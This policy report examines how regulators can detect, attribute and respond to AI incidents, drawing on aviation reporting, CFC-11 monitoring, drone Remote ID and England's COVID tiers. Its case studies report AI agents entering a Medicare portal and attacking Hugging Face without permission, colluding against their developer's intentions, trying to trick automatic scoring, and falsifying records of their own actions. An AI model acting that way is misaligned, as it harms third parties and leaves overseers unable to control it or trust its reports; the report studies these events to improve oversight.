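In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

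A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of an incident or hazard, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. Analysts read the account, call the reporter if they need more detail, and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter, removes other identifying details from the account, and may add the anonymous account to a public database.

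FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source and put it on record. But it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter can produce the stamped strip and meets these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
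- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation in the previous five years;
- the reporter sent the account within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

A pilot who makes an honest mistake has good reason to report it quickly, because a controller may already have noticed. Reporting does not protect a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose.

Data from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) cannot show how often something happens, because people choose whether to report. Suppose reports of one kind of mistake rise from 100 to 200 in a year. If pilots reported a fifth of such mistakes in both years, the true number doubled from 500 to 1,000. If the share they reported rose from a fifth to two-fifths, the true number stayed at 500. The protection from penalties also distorts the sample, because it gives pilots who think they have already been caught the most reason to report.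 NASA does not verify most accounts, and it can't question reporters after returning the strip that identifies them.

ASRS is therefore useful for finding unknown hazards, but it is a poor source of numbers for a regulatory trigger. An AI regulator should expect the same of voluntary incident reports. A rise in their number might mean that models have become more dangerous, or only that developers have become more willing to report incidents.

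### How scientists detected hidden CFC-11 emissions

Manufacturers once widely used the gas CFC-11 for refrigeration and to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and countries agreed to end production by 2010 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the layer. Countries report their own production, and the reported total had been close to zero since 2006.

The atmosphere provides a separate check. CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a roughly known rate, so scientists can calculate emissions from the amount in the air:

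emissions = yearly change in the amount + amount ÷ average lifetime

Suppose, in round figures, that the air holds 5,800 gigagrams of the gas (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes) and that the gas lasts 58 years on average. About 100 gigagrams then disappear each year. If the total falls by only 50 gigagrams in a year, emissions that year must have been about 50. If the fall slows to 35, emissions have risen to about 65.

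Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-depleting CFC-11*, applied this kind of reasoning to measurements from remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, but the decline then slowed by about half. A simple model gave an increase in emissions of 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or about 25 per cent. More detailed simulations showed that changes in the upper atmosphere could explain part of the slowdown, so the true increase might be as little as half that size.

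Other measurements supported the finding. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, which suggested a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with other industrial pollutants. The team suspected unreported new production, because the increase did not look like leakage from old refrigerators and foam.

In *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced the source of the CFC-11 using wind models and frequent readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations at these sites jump when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland. The team estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7 gigagrams a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

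The uncertainty was plus or minus 3 gigagrams at one standard deviation. Doubling that gives a rough 95 per cent range of 1 to 13 gigagrams, so the team could be fairly sure there was an increase but much less sure of its size. The increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The team could not locate the rest because too few stations were near other possible sources.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, supplied details that the measurements could not when it reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese authorities inspected manufacturers and closed illegal production sites. Montzka and colleagues' *A Decline in Global CFC-11 Emissions during 2018–2019* (2021) found that global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to about their 2008–2012 average. Park and colleagues' *A Decline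 in Emissions of CFC-11 and Related Chemicals from Eastern China* (2021) attributed roughly 60 per cent of the fall to eastern China, again with wide uncertainty.

Independent measurements showed that the total was false and were later used to check whether the response had worked. But they took about six years to produce a public finding, and they identified only the region and not the specific factory.

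AI emits nothing that spreads from every source to every monitoring station, as some gases do. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing. Outsiders can test released models but not internal ones. An agent that enters somebody else's system may leave traces in that system's logs, so potential victims are a useful independent source of information if they check their logs and know whom to tell.

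### Incident-reporting rules for AI

AI regulators mostly depend on confidential reports from developers. California, New York and the European Union all require them, but on different terms. The table draws on the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and its guide to the New York law, and on the EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

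| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
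| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | No separate deadline in the Code |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A finding that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Awareness that the developer's model was involved |

New York's deadline for reporting an incident is a fifth as long as California's and harder to postpone. California's law doesn't define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out, so a developer could argue that it discovered an incident only when its investigation ended. In New York, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the reporting period.

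However, a deadline applies only if the event meets the legal definition of an incident, which in California has four parts. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, explains how narrow this definition is in its proposals for amending the Californian rules, which appear alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge.

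A foreign government could therefore steal a model's weights without anyone having to report it, as long as nobody had yet been physically harmed. This defeats much of the purpose of reporting, because a theft gives warning of later harm.

The definition in the European AI Act is also unclear, because legislators wrote it for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so a purely digital break-in might not qualify.

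The Commission tries to close the gap in its guidelines by including serious cybersecurity breaches. One of its examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the rule covers models as attackers as well as targets. The guidelines do not bind courts or companies, and it is also uncertain whether the Act applies to models that a developer uses only internally.

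OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much discretion developers have over which incidents they report. It told the AI Office about a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to LawAI, it did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference.

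LawAI wants California to define incidents by observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm follows. Developers would also have to report near misses, and the reporting duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations. The wider coverage matters because better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model.

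A wider definition would produce more reports of minor events, and officials could overlook a serious one. Ziosi therefore treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California faces in carrying out its law. LawAI's observable categories would help, because officials could sort reports by type of event before anyone assessed the danger. Reports filed under a catch-all for whatever worries the developer would be harder to sort.

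### The first year of California's SB 53

SB 53 was meant to give policymakers evidence. Its first year has produced public frameworks and transparency reports, as well as confidential quarterly summaries from large developers to the Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

Ziosi calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California must still ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. In the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The law's definition can leave out these events when nobody is physically harmed.

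Even when an event meets the definition, the report may contain little information. The developer must give the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. LawAI notes that the law doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services require a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The quarterly summaries cover whatever assessments the developer chose to carry out, so a developer that assesses its internal risks less thoroughly has less to disclose.

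The office may then pass incident reports to certain other authorities, but not to other developers whose models could fail in the same way. The same problem arose in 1974, when United's warning did not reach TWA. The public receives only a yearly summary, the first of which is due in January 2027.

California also has few ways to find out what a developer left out. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be a weaker source than the law's promoters suggested. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects.

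Fines give developers only a modest reason to report bad news. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, but only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million count as large, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of revenue. New York can seek up to $3 million for repeated violations, which is still small for such companies.

California has begun to respond with an executive order that directs state officials to recommend a wider definition of incidents, including loss of control. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that the governor signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors with standards for their independence. These laws could supply the missing check, provided auditors can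 choose which records to examine.

### The Medicare portal case

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a Medicare statistics portal without permission and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

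- **19 June, between 4 and 5 a.m.:** the agent enters the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of billions of past test and training runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives 11 August as the date of discovery.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
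- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** the agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's cyber intelligence service and takes the portal offline.
- **17 September:** the agency briefs advisers to the responsible minister.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the incident.

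The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the effect on personal privacy as minor. But his office did not learn of the access until 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the government then took nine to tell the people in charge of AI and cyber policy.

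A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. Counted from 12 August, California's deadline would have fallen on 27 August and New York's on 15 August. But neither law requires a company to tell a foreign government, and an incident without physical harm might not have met California's definition.

Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this system allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. This is the company's own account, but it supports LawAI's proposal to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that requirement,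 a reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives companies an incentive not to look for incidents.

The nine-day delay inside the government had more ordinary causes. OpenAI had sent its report to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the agency rated the incident as low-impact. On the ninth day, somebody in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute, and nobody had. A single office with a duty to receive AI incident reports and pass them on would have prevented most of this delay.

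The government ordered a Rapid Review in September. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but the government did not publish the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a site that tracks AI incidents, lists several of the recommendations. Under these, the government would consider requiring AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, to be reported within a set time. It would also explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

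The government announced the same day that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists the six proposed duties for frontier AI companies. They would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, rapidly notify the government of incidents, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

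The announcement did not include a draft law, and the government plans to introduce one in 2027. It has yet to define an incident, a frontier AI company or "rapidly", and California's experience suggests that the definition of an incident will matter most. The companies are unlikely to oppose mandatory reporting in principle. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report such breaches and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion.

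### How much secrecy to allow

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some information from the public, because competitors could use details of training data and methods to copy a product. This is already in dispute in California, where AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under 12 headings. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* explains that the law doesn't define how much detail is enough, and that developers fear rivals could reconstruct their training strategies. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for incidents, because knowing that a model entered a government website does little to help a rival build one.

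Security is a better reason for keeping incidents secret, because publishing details of a weakness can help attackers until somebody fixes it. Governments share this concern. During the Medicare case, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Security justifies delaying publication until the weakness is fixed, but not withholding the information permanently.

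Fear of liability is the hardest objection to meet, since it discourages companies from telling even the regulator about risks. Keeping a report from the public does not protect a company if the regulator can use the report to punish it. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the final report of the Australian parliamentary committee on AI recommends barring regulators from using the information in mandatory reports of potential unauthorised activity to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. LawAI suggests that the EU could offer a similar safe harbour, modelled on aviation.

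Such protection may conflict with a new criminal offence for failing to prevent harm, because the offence makes honest reporting riskier for the company. As a compromise modelled on the ASRS conditions, a regulator could protect prompt reports of unintended incidents but still punish recklessness, concealment and late reporting. The protection should also cover individual employees. ASRS lets pilots report without their employer's permission, but most AI rules put the duty to report on the company, whose managers and lawyers decide what to send.

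Regulators can also separate what they receive from what they publish. New York lets developers redact their public documents but requires them to keep the full versions for five years. Under LawAI's proposal for California, the state would send confidential alerts to developers with the same vulnerability and publish anonymised findings later. The Australian committee would place independent evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", so that the regulator depends less on what companies choose to report.

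These designs address most of the reasons for secrecy, but they make it harder for the public to tell whether the regulator did its job. The delays inside the Australian government became public only because Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents. A regulator could avoid this problem by routinely publishing four dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer found it, when the developer reported it and when officials responded. These dates would reveal no trade secrets or security weaknesses.

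## Identifying who is covered and who is responsible

A duty to report incidents has no force until the law specifies which people or companies must report. Regulators have to decide which parties the rules apply to (coverage) and which party in a supply chain must prevent or repair a harm (responsibility). After an incident, they also need to establish who carried out the act (attribution).

A regulatory scheme can define who is covered and who is responsible but still fail to identify the responsible person. Suppose a drone's registered owner lends it to his nephew, who flies it over a football stadium. The rules cover the flight and make the nephew responsible because he is operating the drone. But the register lists only his uncle, so the police need the uncle to tell them who the pilot was.

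### Drone registration and Remote ID

Hobbyists, companies, police forces and criminals can all fly much the same drone, so an officer on the ground can't tell them apart by looking at the machine. The FAA requires owners to register most drones and gives each owner a registration number. Drones weighing 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less are exempt if flown only for recreation. GAO's *Drones* (2024) cites FAA estimates, based on registrations, of about 727,000 commercial and 1.69 million recreational drones at the end of 2022.

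Nobody can read a registration number on a drone 300 feet up, so in January 2021 the FAA issued the Remote ID rule. It requires most drones to broadcast an identifier and their position by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which the FAA calls a "digital license plate". Transmitters built in by the manufacturer also broadcast the operator's location during the flight, while add-on transmitters give the takeoff location instead. Operators may fly without Remote ID in areas the FAA has designated at the request of clubs and schools.

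The broadcast doesn't include a name, and the FAA keeps its register closed to the public to protect owners' privacy, so police have to ask the agency who owns the drone. When GAO reviewed this arrangement, 25 FAA agents handled these requests for the whole country, alongside other work such as drug-smuggling investigations. They typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed the delay with GAO said it would significantly slow their response.

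Many police forces had not yet made such requests. The tribal, state and local agencies that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID, and one said it could be helpful but did not know how to use it in practice. Officials at a large city force had expected to look up owners directly once the rule applied to operators, but found that they couldn't. GAO spoke to only 23 police and drone organisations and did not choose them to be representative, but the FAA itself supplied the figures for the number of agents and their response time.

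The FAA has since fixed part of this problem. By January 2026 it had built an interface that lets authorised users retrieve registration details, and in March it showed police at a conference how to use an application that displays them. GAO still lists two of its four recommendations as open, including one for the Department of Homeland Security to plan its own application. The Department of Justice opted out of the interface and has no direct access to the data. The FAA took about five years to get from a rule that made attribution possible to a tool that local police could use.

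Remote ID is least useful against criminals, who can leave a drone unregistered or turn off its transmitter. Justice officials told GAO that the system may still help, because the FBI could set aside drones with a known operator and concentrate on the others. But a missing signal is only a reason to look more closely, since a hobbyist's lightweight drone can lawfully fly without one.

### Which developers the AI laws cover

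Frontier AI laws decide coverage mainly by the computation used in training, even though better methods keep reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 and call a company that trains a model above it a "frontier developer". The company becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if its revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $500 million. New York also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a company can't avoid the additional duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

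The model must also be a foundation model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* defines this as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a range of tasks. A model trained only on genetic sequences might therefore fall outside the law, however much computation its training used.

Three invented developers show how differently the lines work. Each offers a general-purpose model in the EU, California and New York.

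| Developer | Training operations | Revenue last year, with affiliates | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer |
| Cedar | 6 × 10^25 | $40 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |

Alder has the full set of duties everywhere. Cedar has none under the two state laws, although it is 20 times richer than Alder. In New York, Birch must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework, register with the state, or file summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The civil penalties that the National Law Review describes apply only to large frontier developers, so Birch would not face them if it failed to report an incident.

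Small changes can move a company across these lines. New York's calculation includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. If Cedar spent another 5 × 10^25 operations on either, its total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and it would become a large frontier developer. If Birch's revenue jumped to $900 million in 2027, it would not count as large until 2028.

New York originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature replaced this definition with California's revenue test and also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Revenue roughly indicates which companies can afford compliance staff, but it is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded laboratory that has not yet launched a product may have a very capable model and almost no sales. A legislature could spare companies with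 little revenue some paperwork and still fine them for hiding incidents.

### New York's register of developers

New York has opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. Each company confirms who is authorised to act for it and files a disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially.

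The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have registered by filing a current statement. The fine for certain filing failures or false information is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue. The ban is therefore the more serious threat, if the state is willing to use it. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

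Most companies on this register will be famous, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so officials will learn few new names from it. It is useful because it gives them a current contact and a record of who owns each model. It will not include Birch or Cedar, and it can't show whose agent entered a particular computer system.

### The many-hands problem

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. The business lost more than $1,000, and the agent gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Everyone knew which agent had done this, but it is harder to say who should have prevented it. The model's developer could have made it harder to manipulate, and whoever connected it to the stock and prices could have limited the discounts. The office could have required a person to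 approve unusual purchases, and the users could have stopped talking the agent into bad deals.

When several parties contribute to a harm, each can blame another, and none may have had enough information or control to prevent it alone. This "many-hands problem" is worse for AI agents than for ordinary software because an agent's behaviour depends on its model, its tools, its permissions and the instructions it encounters while working.

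The EU's AI Act divides duties among the model's provider, the provider of the finished system, and the deployer, which uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents strain this division because they widen the gaps in knowledge along the supply chain, and disclosure by providers does not close them. Most of the duties on finished systems apply only to high-risk uses, and an agent doesn't automatically count as high-risk. Supervision is similarly split between national authorities and the European Commission's AI Office.

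A company that alters somebody else's model can also take over the provider's role. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the European Commission assumes this happens when the alteration uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. If the company can't find out or estimate how much the original used, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission describes such cases as exceptional in its *General FAQ*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that takes over the role for a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission.

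The rule has an odd result for Alder's model, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Another company could use 9 × 10^25 operations to modify it and stay below the one-third line of 10^26, though that is nine times the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk in a new model. But if Alder kept its figure secret and the company couldn't estimate it, the line would drop to about 3.3 × 10^24 and the company would be well over it, so whether the company had to comply could depend on whether Alder disclosed the figure.

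One way through the problem is to give the main duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, include this among the factors that legislators should weigh when they choose a target anywhere from chip designers to end users. Suppose an agent that sells theatre tickets sometimes refunds people who never bought one:

- The model's developer could retrain it to be more suspicious for $3 million, which might make it worse at other jobs.
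- The agent's builder could make it check the purchase record first, for $50,000.
- Each of the 400 theatres that use it could check refunds by hand for $2,000, or $800,000 in all.

The builder should have the main duty here, but the theatres need a duty to report false refunds because they notice them. If the builder has no money or no office in the country, the regulator needs to hold somebody else to account, most likely the theatres, even if the builder could fix the problem cheaply. Similarly, when several organisations develop a model together, the EU normally treats the project's coordinator as the provider.

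### Attribution in the Hugging Face breach

Responsibility for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was unusually simple. OpenAI had trained the models, built and run the agents, and set their task, a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI was also plainly one of the companies that frontier laws are meant to cover, but attribution still failed.

- **8 July:** OpenAI starts a batch of tests with agents that it intends to keep isolated from one another.
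- **11–13 July:** agents from the tests attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has reported it to law enforcement.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** an internal alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** the investigation links OpenAI's own agents to the attack.
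- **21 July:** OpenAI announces this publicly.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and METR publish reports.

Forlini (2026) reports the 17 July contact in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The contact suggests that OpenAI still thought it might be a victim four days after the attack ended.

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that it had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was behind the attack, but it still did not know which model the agents used or who ran them. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main part of the attack to a research model that the company used only internally, with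 some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The victim could therefore work out what had happened but not who had done it. The answer came from OpenAI's records nine days after the attack began, and became public because OpenAI chose to announce it. OpenAI might have found it sooner, because in late May one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant.

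Outside evidence in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) supports the central finding. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another against OpenAI's intentions and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

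METR also corrected OpenAI's explanation of why it happened. OpenAI (2026) first announced that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that aim.

The inquiry had limits that a regulator should not copy. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, agents had falsified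 some of what they had done. The falsifications were small, but investigators can no longer assume that an agent's own record is accurate, so they need copies of the important logs where the agents can't reach them.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Many developers rent their computers from cloud companies, which know who pays the bill and how much computation they buy. A rule could require these companies to verify large customers' identities, much as banks do before opening an account. This would mostly help regulators identify which developers are covered. If Birch trained a large model without telling a regulator, its cloud company could report the purchase before the model was finished. If investigators traced an attack to a rented machine, the records could also help them identify who was responsible.

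This has little basis in current law. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. It had not finalized the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required operators of large computer clusters to identify customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model. The laws that California and New York did pass impose duties on developers instead.

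Customer checks would require cloud companies to hold identity documents that thieves could steal, and judging whether a customer is training a model may require the companies to monitor confidential work. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules aimed at the early stages of the supply chain tend to be blunt. A cloud company, for example, would have to check weather forecasters and film studios to find a handful of AI developers.

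A determined customer can also evade the checks. If a customer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations equally among six cloud companies, each sees only 2 × 10^25. Splitting the run makes training slower and more expensive, but the cloud companies could spot it only by sharing customer data. Customers can also rent through a shell company, go to a provider abroad or buy their own chips. The checks would not have warned of the Hugging Face breach either, because OpenAI was a legitimate company with an obvious reason to use a lot of computation.

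### Identifiers for AI agents

An agent identifier would work like a drone's Remote ID. When an agent contacts a website, it would present a code that identifies the company or person responsible for it, and perhaps the model it runs on. The company could add a digital signature to make the code hard to forge. If the agent misbehaved, the website's operator could then contact the right company at once.

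Neither the frontier laws in California and New York nor the EU's AI Act requires such identifiers. Some laws require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. New York, for instance, requires operators of AI companions to remind users regularly that they are talking to a bot, according to The Paypers. Such notices don't help a website whose visitor is somebody else's agent.

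Identifiers would work best for agents whose operators are careless but honest. A criminal could omit the identifier, and an agent that took over another person's account might appear under that person's name. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to reach the internet, so OpenAI would have had no reason to give them identifiers. Websites could refuse or restrict agents without a valid identifier, but they would often struggle to tell these agents from people, and might end up requiring everyone to identify themselves.

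A permanent code would also create a privacy problem even if everyone obeyed the rules, because websites could compare records and follow one person's agent from a pharmacy to a bank to a dating service. The FAA's Remote ID scheme offers a partial solution, since it may eventually let drones broadcast a temporary session code instead of a fixed serial number. An agent could likewise use a new code for each task, with only the registrar able to connect the codes to an operator.

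The registrar would then have to answer quickly. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. A victim who waited 48 hours for a name, as American police did with drones, would have learned it after most of the damage was done. The registrar could release a working contact at the company immediately, but require a formal request from the police or a regulator before revealing a private user's identity.

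## Control measures that can be tightened and relaxed in steps

Once a regulator knows that a risk has risen and who is responsible, it still needs a suitable response. Suppose a food inspector finds bits of metal in bread from a large bakery. If the metal came from one slicing machine, she can stop that machine and recall the bread it cut. This deals with the danger within hours while the other machines keep running, and the stopped machine can restart once an engineer replaces the blade. If she can only close the whole bakery, she will hesitate, and people will go on eating the bread.

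Stopping the machine that is putting metal in the bread is a precise control measure. It acts on the source of the risk, takes effect quickly, leaves low-risk activity alone, and is easy to reverse. It should also be one of several steps, so that the inspector can tighten controls if metal turns up again and relax them once the bread is clean.

### England's COVID-19 tiers

England tried a graduated scheme on a whole population in autumn 2020, and researchers estimated what each step achieved. The government announced three tiers on 12 October:

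- **Tier 1** was the default. Pubs and restaurants had to close at 10 p.m., and no more than six people could meet.
- **Tier 2** added restrictions on meeting people from other households. The government also advised residents to avoid unnecessary journeys.
- **Tier 3** added the closure of hospitality and leisure venues, such as pubs.

Ministers could move an area to a higher tier if infections rose, but the decision was partly political. By the end of October all the major northern cities were in Tier 3, according to *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*. Most of the rest of the north was in Tier 2, along with the Midlands, London and parts of Essex.

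Davies, Barnard and colleagues (2021), in *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*, estimated how much each tier reduced R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks only when R is below 1. Hospital admissions and deaths respond too slowly to show the effect of a new rule, so the team used phone location data and a survey of people's daily contacts.

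The table gives their estimates for the two upper tiers and for the national lockdown that followed, when schools stayed open. The last two columns are an illustration in which R starts at 1.2 and 1,000 people are infected.

| Measure | Estimated cut in R (95% interval) | R after the measure | Infections five rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | 1.20 | 2,488 |
| Tier 2 | 2% (0–4) | 1.18 | 2,249 |
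| Tier 3 | 10% (6–14) | 1.08 | 1,469 |
| National lockdown | 22% (15–29) | 0.94 | 718 |

In this example, Tier 2 hardly changes the epidemic's growth, Tier 3 slows it, and only the lockdown makes the epidemic shrink. In reality, infections kept rising in every region, and on 31 October the government announced a four-week lockdown from 5 November.

The team projected that the tiers would still reduce deaths between October and March from 58,500 to 48,600, and that a four-week lockdown as strict as the one in Wales would reduce them further to 36,800. But one tier achieved almost nothing, and the strictest was too weak for the situation. A list of measures in order of severity therefore doesn't show that any of them is strong enough.

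The lockdown also reduced R by less than the team had expected. They had assumed that English people would respond as the Welsh had to similar rules, which would have reduced R by 32 per cent, but phone data from November implied a reduction of only 22 per cent. A regulator has to measure the effect of each step, even if the same step has worked elsewhere.

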